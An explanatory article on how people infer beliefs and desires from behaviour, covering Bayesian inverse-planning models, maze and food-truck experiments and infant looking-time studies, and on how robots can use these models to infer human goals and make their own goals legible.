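# How people infer beliefs and desires from behaviour, and how robots can be made understandable through it

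## How people read minds from behaviour, and what that asks of a robot

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to predict their actions from those states. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how people do this, and roboticists have adopted these models. A robot can use them to infer what a person wants and believes, and to choose movements from which a person will correctly infer what the robot is doing.

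A person sits beside a robot arm, with a red cup on the left of the table and a blue cup on the right. The arm starts to move and bends left. Well before the gripper arrives, the person concludes that the robot is going for the red cup, and perhaps reaches for the blue one. The person infers this from the motion, the layout of the table, and the assumption that an arm heading for the blue cup would not go left. If a tall box stood in front of the blue cup, the same bend would be ambiguous, because a sensible route to that cup might pass the box on the left. If the box also blocked the robot's camera, the person might think the robot was going for the red cup because it had not seen the blue one. In this example, the person is the observer, who watches and infers, and the robot is the actor, but the roles can be reversed.

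### Minds behind movements

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees infer the mental states of others. They called this ability a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly in others and inferring them makes it possible to make predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that, for instance, hung too high or lay outside the cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on one problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah inferred that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They admitted that this experiment could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence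 or picking what she would have done herself.

Research on children produced a sharper test, the false-belief task that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) calls it the canonical measure of the ability. A child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave, and then a second character moves it. The child is asked where the first character will look for the object on returning. The right answer is the original place, because the first character still believes the object is there. A child who keeps track of only the object will name the new place.

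Adults attribute minds to things on very little evidence. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used cardboard cut-outs to make a film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduates, all women, to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she eventually called the large triangle "he". Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a girl.

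In a second group, 35 of 36 viewers called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. This figure needs some caution, because Heider and Simmel had told the group to treat the shapes as people and had asked why the triangles fought. But the agreement also had a basis in the film, in which the large triangle does most of the hitting, the small one backs away, and the small triangle and the disc come and go together. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. People therefore saw agents almost however the film was shown, while the story they told depended on the details of the movement. This dependence on movement is the useful finding for a robot designer, because changing how a machine moves can change what people think it wants.

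### Three ways to predict a machine

Treating a triangle or a robot arm as if it wants something can be justified because the strategy often works, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981). He compares it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do. Anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, however, it may no longer work as designed, and one has to return to the physical stance. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and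 want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

His favourite example is a chess computer. It has too many parts for a physical prediction, and the best ones are too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent does better to ask what the best move would be. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, similarly expect that when robots have to cope with everyday situations such as traffic, people will often have only the robot's apparent beliefs and goals to go on. The engineer who wrote the arm's software might well predict the arm's behaviour from the design stance, but the person at the table has never seen that software.

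Dennett also gives rules for working out what a system believes. The observer assumes it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far, and attributes a false belief only with a special explanation. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality if its behaviour requires it. Under the first rule, the observer would not assume that the robot knows about the hidden blue cup, because its camera has had no chance to pick it up.

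Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour relies on the assumption that actors take efficient means to their goals, given what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, trace this assumption to Dennett and call it the principle of rationality. Infants seem to hold a version of it before they can talk. In experiments that Baker and colleagues review, infants of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move to a goal, and expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route even after the surroundings changed. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, they could infer the third. Gergely and colleagues, who ran some of these experiments, proposed that infants need no notion of belief to make these inferences. An observer does need one when the actor has not seen everything the observer has.

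### Probability and planning in plain words

The principle rules out some explanations but doesn't identify the right one. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. All three explanations fit what the observer saw, so the observer has to weigh them.

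Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this weighing. It multiplies how probable each explanation was beforehand by how probable the observation would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the arm bends left 80 per cent of the time when it is going for the red cup and 20 per cent of the time when it is going for the blue one. After seeing it bend left, an observer who had thought the two cups equally likely should be 80 per cent sure of red, while one who had expected blue three times out of four should be only 57 per cent sure of red.

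The 80 and the 20 come from a model of how actors choose what to do, usually a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the actor, the effects of each action (which may be uncertain) and the costs or rewards. It assumes that the actor knows the current state. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state includes the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the ball may not land where the player wants it, and each stroke has a cost of one. Planning means finding the actions with the lowest expected total cost. Inverse planning runs the model backwards to infer from the strokes which hole the player was aiming at.

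Often the actor does not know the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this case. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard introduction for artificial intelligence. In a stock example, which appears in the teaching slides *POMDP Tutorial*, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the actor can listen before opening either. Listening gives the tiger's correct position 85 per cent of the time. An actor with no idea at the start is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left after hearing it there once, and 97 per cent sure after hearing it there twice. These probabilities make up the actor's belief state, and the actor has to base its choices on them because it cannot see where the tiger is.

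The two models can lead an observer to different conclusions about the same action. An actor who opens the tiger's door may have reasoned perfectly and been unlucky, but an observer who assumes the actor knew everything would have to conclude that the actor wanted to meet the tiger.

### Who infers what about whom

When a person and a robot are at the same table, the person can infer the robot's goals and beliefs, as in the scene with the cups. The robot can infer the person's goals and beliefs, and it can also infer what the person expects of it. A robot "infers" when its software computes how probable various goals or beliefs are. Such estimates are already common in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot jointly control a movement and the robot has to guess the target to help. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave (2024)* points out that most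 such work models the person's goals and leaves out what the person expects of the robot.

In the remaining inference, the robot predicts what the person will infer about it, which is called second-order theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff noted that people nest mental states in this way ("Mary knows that John thinks he will win") and become uncomfortable at about four steps. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, write the robot's version as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot, O the observer and G the goal. They argue that a robot needs this second level whenever it tries to make its goal obvious, because its actions have to be clear within the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong. If the arm has a stiff joint and must swing left before it can reach anything, a person who does not know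 about the joint will at first think every reach is for the red cup.

Even with no such misunderstanding, an actor that only pursues its goal can leave observers unsure what that goal is. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) animated a robot whose goals included helping a small cube of cheese to reach a coloured tile. When the robot followed its best plan, the cheese got there unaided and the robot went to a tile of its own, so viewers could not tell whether the robot was helpful or indifferent. They then had a program search for the sequence of moves that would most strongly convince a simulated observer that the robot was helpful. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back. In one of their studies with human viewers, animations produced by this method made people nine times more likely to identify the relationship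 between two characters correctly. Events in a cartoon can be arranged for effect, but a physical robot also has a job to finish.

Second-order reasoning can also concern knowledge. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built an on-screen learner that a person teaches a card-sorting rule by example. Teachers tend to overestimate what a learner has picked up. This learner continually estimates what its teacher thinks it knows. When that estimate differs from what it does know, it displays a correction, for example that the rule might concern shape but could still concern fill. In a study with usable data from 30 people, the teachers chose more informative cards for this learner than for versions without the second-order model. Those versions could also make two statements at a time, so the amount of feedback is unlikely to explain the gain.

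Jung objects to this whole approach, arguing that people create social meaning together as they respond to each other, rather than decoding it from movements. A hand raised and moved from side to side could be a greeting, and it becomes one when somebody responds to it as one. Jung grants that theory of mind has led to major advances in robotics, but expects robots that rely on it to plateau. The objection seems strongest for greetings, turn-taking and other exchanges in which neither party has settled beforehand what is going on. It is weaker for the arm and the cups, because the arm's software has a target before anyone responds, and the person's guess about that target is either right or wrong.

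### Whether the robot really believes anything

A person who says that the robot "thinks there is only one cup" may predict the arm's movements very well, whether or not the robot thinks. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) leaves that question open. Its definition requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to such systems helps to explain and predict what they do, not that they "really have beliefs and desires". Thellman and colleagues illustrate the point with Donald Duck. Viewers understand that he is angry with the chipmunks who are after his pancakes without supposing that he exists. Many people appear to take a similar view of robots. In a pilot survey of 66 people reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026), 71.2 per cent chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions.

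Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, objects that attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so nobody can attribute one and remain uncommitted. People can instead *accept* the claim for the sake of prediction, much as they accept a premise for the sake of argument. This changes how we describe what the person at the table is doing, but it does not make a good prediction evidence of a mind.

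In *True Believers*, Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a believer in the fullest sense. He contrasts this with a realist view, on which having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about the inside of the head that outsiders can only make good guesses about. For a realist, then, no amount of successful prediction proves that a system has beliefs.

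But Dennett's standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. He dismisses the idea that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, since attributing this belief and desire to it predicts nothing we did not already know. A thermostat does a little better, but its supposed belief about the temperature of a room would serve equally well as a belief about the water level in a tank if somebody wired it to different equipment. A robot arm that chooses between two cups is much closer to the thermostat than to a person. Still, an observer can use the same calculation to work out where the arm is going, whichever view of belief is correct.

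## Inferring a goal by running planning in reverse

Baker and colleagues worked out this calculation in 2009 for a simple actor, a dot that crosses a maze to reach one of several marked places. The observer sees the whole maze, and the model assumes that the actor knows it just as well, so the observer only has to infer where the actor is going.

### From a goal to actions

The maze is a grid with walls, 17 squares wide and 9 high in the first experiments. The state consists of the positions of the actor, the walls and the goals. At each step the actor can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A move north, south, east or west costs 1, and a diagonal move costs √2, the distance it covers. Staying put also costs 1, which gives the actor a reason to keep going. The costs stop once it reaches the goal.

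The model first computes the cost of reaching the goal from each square. A standard algorithm repeatedly recomputes each square's cost from the costs of its neighbours until the numbers settle. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the negative of the sum of that action's cost and the expected cost of the rest of the trip, so lower-cost routes have higher values.

A perfectly rational actor would always take the action with the highest value. People don't expect that of anyone, so the model uses a softer rule called *softmax*:

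P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The vertical bar means "given", and exp is the exponential function, which turns a difference in cost into a ratio of probabilities. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in cost affect the choice of action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is high, the actor almost always takes the best one.

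### From actions back to a goal

The observer has the opposite problem, since the actions are visible and the goal is not. Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer must rescale the results to add up to one. P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer gets P(actions | goal) by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the steps the actor has taken.

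Suppose an actor stands on a line between goals A and B, five steps from each, and can step either way. If the goal is A, a step towards A leaves four more, for a total of 5, while a step towards B leaves six more, for a total of 7. Only the difference of 2 affects the softmax. With β = 1, the probability of a step towards A is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for a step towards B. If the goal is B, the two probabilities swap.

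An observer who began with no preference should therefore be 88 per cent sure of A after seeing one step towards it. A second step raises this to 0.88² ÷ (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98 per cent. With β = 0.5 the figures are 73 and 88 per cent, so an observer who expects a more erratic actor needs two steps to become as sure as the other observer was after one. (The example assumes that the actor heads straight for the goal after the step in question. The full model also counts the cost of slips the actor may make later.)

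On a line, every step favours one goal over the other, but in a maze the walls determine which movements are informative, and a long stretch may reveal nothing about the goal. In one of the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, goals A and B are in the two right-hand corners and a wall stands between them and the actor. The path round the top of the wall is close to the shortest route to either goal, so neither the model's inferences nor human observers' judgements clearly favoured one goal until the actor had passed the wall. The conclusion also depends on routes that the actor could have taken but didn't. When the wall had a gap in it, the same path counted against B, because an actor heading for B would have gone through the gap.

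### Goals that change, and goals with a stop on the way

The formula doesn't specify what sort of thing a goal is. Baker and colleagues compared three answers, each with a different prior, the P(goal) in Bayes' rule. The simplest prior assumes that the actor has one fixed goal throughout, so any detour must be noise. If the actor on the line takes one step towards A and then one back towards B, the two steps cancel out and the observer again gives each goal a 50 per cent chance.

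A second prior allows the goal to change. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) models this with a fixed chance that the actor switches goals before each new step. In the two-goal example, with β = 1 and a 25 per cent chance of switching, the observer is 88 per cent sure of A after the first step. Allowing for a possible switch lowers this to 69 per cent before the second step. When the actor then steps towards B, the probability of A drops to 23 per cent, making B the more likely goal.

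The third prior allows for a subgoal, a place the actor wants to pass through on the way to its final goal. These priors correspond to the three explanations for why the woman in the street turned and ran the other way.

Baker and colleagues also compared the three models with a simpler rule, which uses only the latest movement and picks whatever the actor has just moved towards as the goal. They treated this rule as an extreme case of changing goals, in which the actor may pick a new goal at random before every step. An observer using it doesn't need to remember the earlier path, and is 88 per cent sure of B after the step back, as if the first step had never happened.

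### Three experiments with aliens in mazes

To find out which assumption people make, Baker and colleagues showed participants from an MIT pool short animations of characters described as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips of an alien moving part of the way and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by the same alien and predicted whether it would take a direct route from a new starting place or one that passed through a possible subgoal.

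The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Assumption about the goal | During the action | Afterwards | Predicting later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

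The model with changing goals did best in the first two experiments. In the first, its lead over the latest-movement rule looks small because the two make similar predictions for most clips. Their predictions differ when an alien has gone round a wall with a gap in it and its last few moves fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they took the earlier detour into account, while the latest-movement rule rated the two about equally likely. When the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B straight away, which the fixed-goal model failed to predict. In the second experiment, both models with a single final goal had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied along it, which explains why those models correlated poorly with people's answers.

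Predicting later trips requires a more stable goal than the changing-goals model assumes. That model treats every detour as a change of mind, which implies that the alien will keep changing its mind unpredictably. People instead inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same square, but not when a wall explained the bend in its path. They became surer of the subgoal with each trip. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, describes an earlier study by the same researchers that found the same pattern with a mouse running to a piece of cheese. All 16 observers knew that the mouse usually ran more or less directly to the cheese. They still expected this after one trip, but gradually stopped expecting it as more trips passed through the same unmarked spot.

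These correlations are very high for psychology, but they are with average ratings, which can follow the model closely even if individuals reason more crudely. Baker and colleagues also fitted β separately in each experiment, with best values ranging from 0.5 to 5. This seems less worrying, because the best-performing model did well across a broad range of values and they used a method that guards against overfitting.

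No single prior matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen so far. In support, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment. The model that best matched people's judgments always gave the paths the highest probability. The explanation is sensible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and none of the three experiments was designed to test it.

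The set-up also made the inference easier, because participants knew that the dots were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, saw the possible goals marked with letters. The results don't show whether people apply a theory of how others plan or imagine what they would do themselves, since the same equations describe both. The model can't represent an actor with a false belief, and a low β allows for random mistakes but not for consistently bad planning.

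### Infants and efficient action

Adults have had decades of practice at guessing others' goals, so it is hard to tell from their judgements where the ability comes from. Infants can't rate goals on a scale, so researchers measure how long they look at events. In a typical study, researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly, often until the infant loses interest, and then show two new events. If infants look longer at the one that breaks a rule, the researchers conclude that they expected the rule to hold.

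Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method to test whether infants expect actions to be efficient. Twelve-month-olds watched a small ball jump over a barrier to reach a larger ball. The experimenters then took the barrier away, and the small ball either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Other infants, who had first seen the small ball make the same jump with the barrier behind it and not in its way, looked equally long at both events.

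The model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* reproduces both results. After a jump over a real barrier, the model infers that the ball's goal is simply to reach the other ball, so a needless jump becomes very improbable. After a needless jump, it infers a more complicated goal, to reach the other ball by way of a point on the curve. A second needless jump is then about as probable as a straight path. The model therefore predicts the comparison group's lack of a preference, although small samples could also produce it.

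*Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) reviews the studies that followed. Researchers have repeated the finding in 12-month-olds with puppets, people and hands in place of balls. Infants of the same age also seem able to infer an obstacle they cannot see. When a screen hid the place that the ball jumped over, they looked longer if removing the screen revealed no obstacle. Nine-month-olds did not, which suggests that this kind of inference develops later than the basic expectation of efficiency. Similarly, infants of 10 and 12 months expected efficiency from a person whose earlier reaches for a ball had failed, whereas 8-month-olds expected it only from a person who had succeeded. To be much help to a partner in the middle of a task, an observer has to infer the goal before the partner reaches it.

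In one study in Wik's review, infants aged six and a half months expected efficient action from a human and from a humanoid robot, but not from a moving box. In a later study, infants of that age did expect efficient action from a box that sometimes went round an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A humanlike body thus helps, but varied movement can apparently make up for the lack of one.

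Infants also seem to have some idea of how much effort an action takes. In experiments that Liu (2020) summarises in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, six-month-olds watched a character leap over tall barriers and then face a low one. They looked longer when it jumped much higher than it needed to than when it made a suitably low jump. A simple rule that agents go round obstacles would not explain this difference, because both jumps cleared the barrier.

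Infants may have such expectations about an action even if they have never performed it themselves. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 three-month-olds, who were too young to reach for and pick up objects. After seeing a hand reach over a barrier and make an object light up by touching it, the infants looked longer at a needlessly curved reach than at a direct one once the barrier was gone. They showed no such difference when the hand had stopped short of the object, which lit up half a second later. The same comparison in a preregistered experiment gave the same result.

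### How much a goal is worth

So far the goal has been a place or an object that the actor either wants or doesn't. People also infer how *much* someone wants a thing from the trouble that person will take to get it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, describe this inference with a simple equation:

U = R − C

Here U is the utility of an action to the actor, R is the reward from the goal and C is the cost of the action. The observer assumes that the actor tries to maximize U, and uses Bayes' rule to infer R and C from what the actor does.

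In the first experiment, 24 ten-month-olds watched a cartoon character that jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium barrier. To reach a second companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If staying put is worth nothing, the reward from the first companion must be smaller than the effort of the medium jump, and the reward from the second must be larger. The character should therefore prefer the second companion. In the test, both companions stood equally far away on level ground. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the first companion and 21.8 seconds when it chose the second.

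Higher barriers also require longer and faster jumps, so infants might have been tracking those instead of effort. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment using ramps of different steepness, with distance and speed held constant, and a third using gaps of different widths, with jump height held constant. Both gave similar results. Across all 80 infants, average looking time was 27.0 seconds when the character chose the less valued companion and 21.6 seconds when it chose the more valued one. The character had earlier approached and refused each companion equally often, so infants could not have worked out its preference by counting its choices. Of the computer models the researchers compared, only one that combined reward with a general notion of effort accounted for all of these results and earlier findings on infants.

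The inference may be narrower than the equation implies. In looking-time experiments, other ten-month-olds did not expect an agent to choose whichever of two identical objects was easier to reach, or the larger of two rewards that took the same effort. Both choices follow from U = R − C at least as directly as the one Liu and colleagues tested. In *Better Together*, a study of 14-month-olds, infants did look longer when an agent took the more costly of two routes to the same goal, for 10.3 seconds against 8.1. Infants may learn to compare options between 10 and 14 months, but the displays also differed, since the younger infants saw a choice between two objects and the older ones saw a choice between two routes to a single goal.

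### What looking times can show

A common objection to all these studies is that infants look longer at whatever is visually new, and that researchers mistake this for surprise at a broken rule. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the objection on 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, some about the actions of agents and others about the behaviour of physical objects. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but unsurprising event than at the last familiar one, which measured their response to visual novelty. They looked 2.1 seconds longer at the surprising event than at the unsurprising one, which measured their response to a broken expectation.

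Infants who lost interest in the familiar event faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to surprising events. If both reactions reflected the same attraction to new sights, both should have been stronger in these infants. This is good evidence that infants respond to something beyond how an event looks. The size of the effect is less certain. One statistical test found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and another found none. Correcting for any missing results reduces the effect from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, which is still reliably above zero.

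Wik looked only at studies of efficient action, with 1,020 infants, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The effect was close to zero in the comparison conditions, most of which showed infants an actor that had already behaved inefficiently. Wik also found evidence of publication bias, so 0.43 is probably too high. A recent failure to replicate a related finding is another reason for caution. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a test by 37 laboratories of the well-known claim that infants prefer characters who help others up a hill. Some of the 567 infants analysed saw a version with no helping. Among those who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49 per cent chose the helper, no different from chance. The study recorded which character infants picked with their hands and did not test efficiency, but it shows that an influential infant finding can fail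 to reappear in a large sample.

Even when reliable, a difference of a few seconds in a group's average looking time shows only which of two events infants found less expected. It doesn't give the probability that an infant assigns to each goal, so it can't test the softmax formula as adults' ratings can. Liu and colleagues claim only that infants rank the two rewards, and leave open whether infants understand "cost" as felt effort or physical force.

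Looking times also leave it unclear whether infants think about minds at all. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* interpreted its result as evidence that they do. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely (1998), who had both worked on that study, favoured the view that infants need no notion of belief here. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, they argued that the barrier and the place where the ball ends up are enough to predict its path. The 2009 maze model is similar because it assumes that the actor's beliefs match the real layout of the maze. Explanations with and without beliefs predict the same looking times when the actor is right about its surroundings, so researchers need an actor who is mistaken to tell them apart.

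## Inferring beliefs and desires together

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studthe case of a hungry student who is choosing between food trucks and can be mistaken. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. As the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

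People who watch this scene infer that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears. They also infer that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The goal-only maze model can't produce these inferences, because its actor always knows the real layout. It could only explain the walk as a slip, a change of mind or a wish to visit the far corner.

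### How seeing, believing and wanting fit together

The 2017 model replaces the MDP with a POMDP. The student's belief state gives a probability to each of three possible worlds, in which the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck, or nothing. His desires are numbers that represent how much he would enjoy eating at each truck. Every step he takes carries a small penalty.

For a single action, the observer's calculation is:

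P(beliefs, desires, view, world | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | world) × P(old belief, desires, world)

The right-hand side is easiest to read backwards, in the order in which things happen to the student:

- P(old belief, desires, world) is how likely the observer thought each combination was beforehand. The model starts with a wide range of beliefs and desires, all about equally likely.
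- P(view | world) covers what the student can see. The model assumes that he notices everything in a straight line of sight, in any direction, and nothing behind a wall.
- P(new belief | view, old belief) applies Bayes' rule on the student's behalf. Suppose he starts out 60 per cent sure of the Mexican truck and gives 20 per cent each to the Lebanese truck and an empty spot. These figures stay the same while the building blocks his view. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability goes to 100 per cent.
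- P(action | new belief, desires) is the softmax rule from the maze model, applied to the utility that the student can expect given what he believes.

The full model repeats this for every step. The student's desires stay fixed throughout, while his beliefs change with what he sees.

Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, and vice versa. Suppose checking the far spot makes lunch 10 points worse for the student whatever he finds there, he would enjoy a Mexican lunch 40 points more than a Korean one, and he likes Lebanese food least. Checking is then worthwhile if he thinks the Mexican truck is more than 25 per cent likely to be there, since 0.25 × 40 = 10. If he would enjoy the Mexican lunch only 20 points more, he has to think the truck is more than 50 per cent likely to be there. An observer who sees only the walk can't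 tell whether he was hopeful about finding the truck or just very keen on Mexican food.

The same ambiguity arises outside the food-truck example. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier version of this work, describes a student called Harold who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably thought it was open, but he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

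### A version small enough to do by hand

In a simplified version of the food-truck problem, the observer infers only which truck is the student's favourite. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. The observer starts by treating each truck as equally likely to be the favourite, and assumes the student thinks that if he can't yet see his favourite, it may well be in the far spot.

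| Favourite truck | Chance of walking past the Korean truck | Chance of then turning back from the Lebanese truck | Product | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 82% |
| Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9% |

After the student walks past the Korean truck, Mexican and Lebanese are each 47 per cent likely to be the favourite, and Korean has dropped to 5 per cent. Turning back then makes Lebanese much less likely. The three products add up to 0.99, and dividing each by this total gives the final column. Mexican ends up most likely because it is the only favourite that makes both actions likely.

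The observer can work out the student's initial belief in the same way. Suppose a student who prefers Mexican food would walk on with probability 0.9 if he expected the Mexican truck and 0.3 if he expected an empty spot. If the two beliefs were equally likely at first, seeing him walk on makes it three times as likely that he expected the truck as that he expected an empty spot. The full model infers beliefs and desires at once. It also gives each truck its own value, so it can infer that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese, which the reduced version can't.

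### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people from an MIT participant pool watched short animations of a student looking for lunch. They rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each food truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenes, which differed in the buildings, the starting place, the path and whether a truck was parked in the far spot.

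The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 online participants knew what the actor wanted, but had to infer what he had seen. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in unknown order at the north, west and east ends of a building. The actor liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and kept searching until he found the best cart that was open. The Colombian cart was always open, but either of the others might be closed. In each of 19 scenes, participants saw only the actor's path and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

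In one scene, the actor looks north, goes far enough to see the west cart, and returns to eat at the north one. He can't have found an open Afghani cart in the north, or he would have stayed. He also returned without checking the east, so he must have known that nothing better was there. His path makes sense if the north cart was Burmese and the west one was Afghani but closed, which puts the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

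To make such inferences, the observer has to consider every possible state of the world. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out this kind of calculation for a series of actions, multiplying the factors for perception, belief and action at each step, then adding up the results over all the possible states.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. *TrueBelief* assumes the actor knows where everything is. *NoCost* still represents the actor's beliefs but treats walking as effortless. *MotionHeuristic* leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings directly from cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with average human judgements on scenes not used to fit the models.

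| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The two models with a part removed failed almost completely on beliefs. TrueBelief's failure is unsurprising, since it can't represent a mistaken belief. NoCost's failure shows that effort is evidence about belief. If walking took no effort, the student might check the far spot with hardly any hope of finding his favourite, so checking would reveal little about what he expected.

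The full model did worst on initial beliefs, where MotionHeuristic did about as well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already suggested that beliefs are harder to infer than desires because actions show them less directly. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her reach shows what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

Even the high figure for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right mainly about which types of scene reveal which desires. The scenes fall into seven types, according to how many trucks were present and whether the student went straight to lunch, looked round the building, turned back or went on. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the small differences in people's desire ratings. The detailed geometry of the scenes did not measurably improve its predictions for desires, and it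 helped only modestly for beliefs.

The first experiment also left out five scenes in which the student took the longer way round a building for no possible reason. The 2011 paper, which describes the same design and number of participants and probably reports the same data, included these scenes, and they accounted for most of the model's largest errors. *Modelling theory of mind* (Csibra, 2017), a commentary on the food-truck study, notes that the model explicitly relies on the assumption that actors are rational. The model is therefore least useful when no belief or desire would make sense of what an actor does.

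### Separating costs from rewards

Both experiments used the same cost per step for every actor. In life, the same climb is harder for one person than for another, so an observer may have to infer the cost as well as the reward. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people do this from early childhood. They expand the equation U = R − C into a general account of how people explain choices.

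In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds said that the puppet preferred crackers, although counting its choices alone would suggest that it liked both equally. Both choices make sense if crackers are worth 6 to the puppet, cookies are worth 5, and having to reach farther for the crackers reduces their value by 2.

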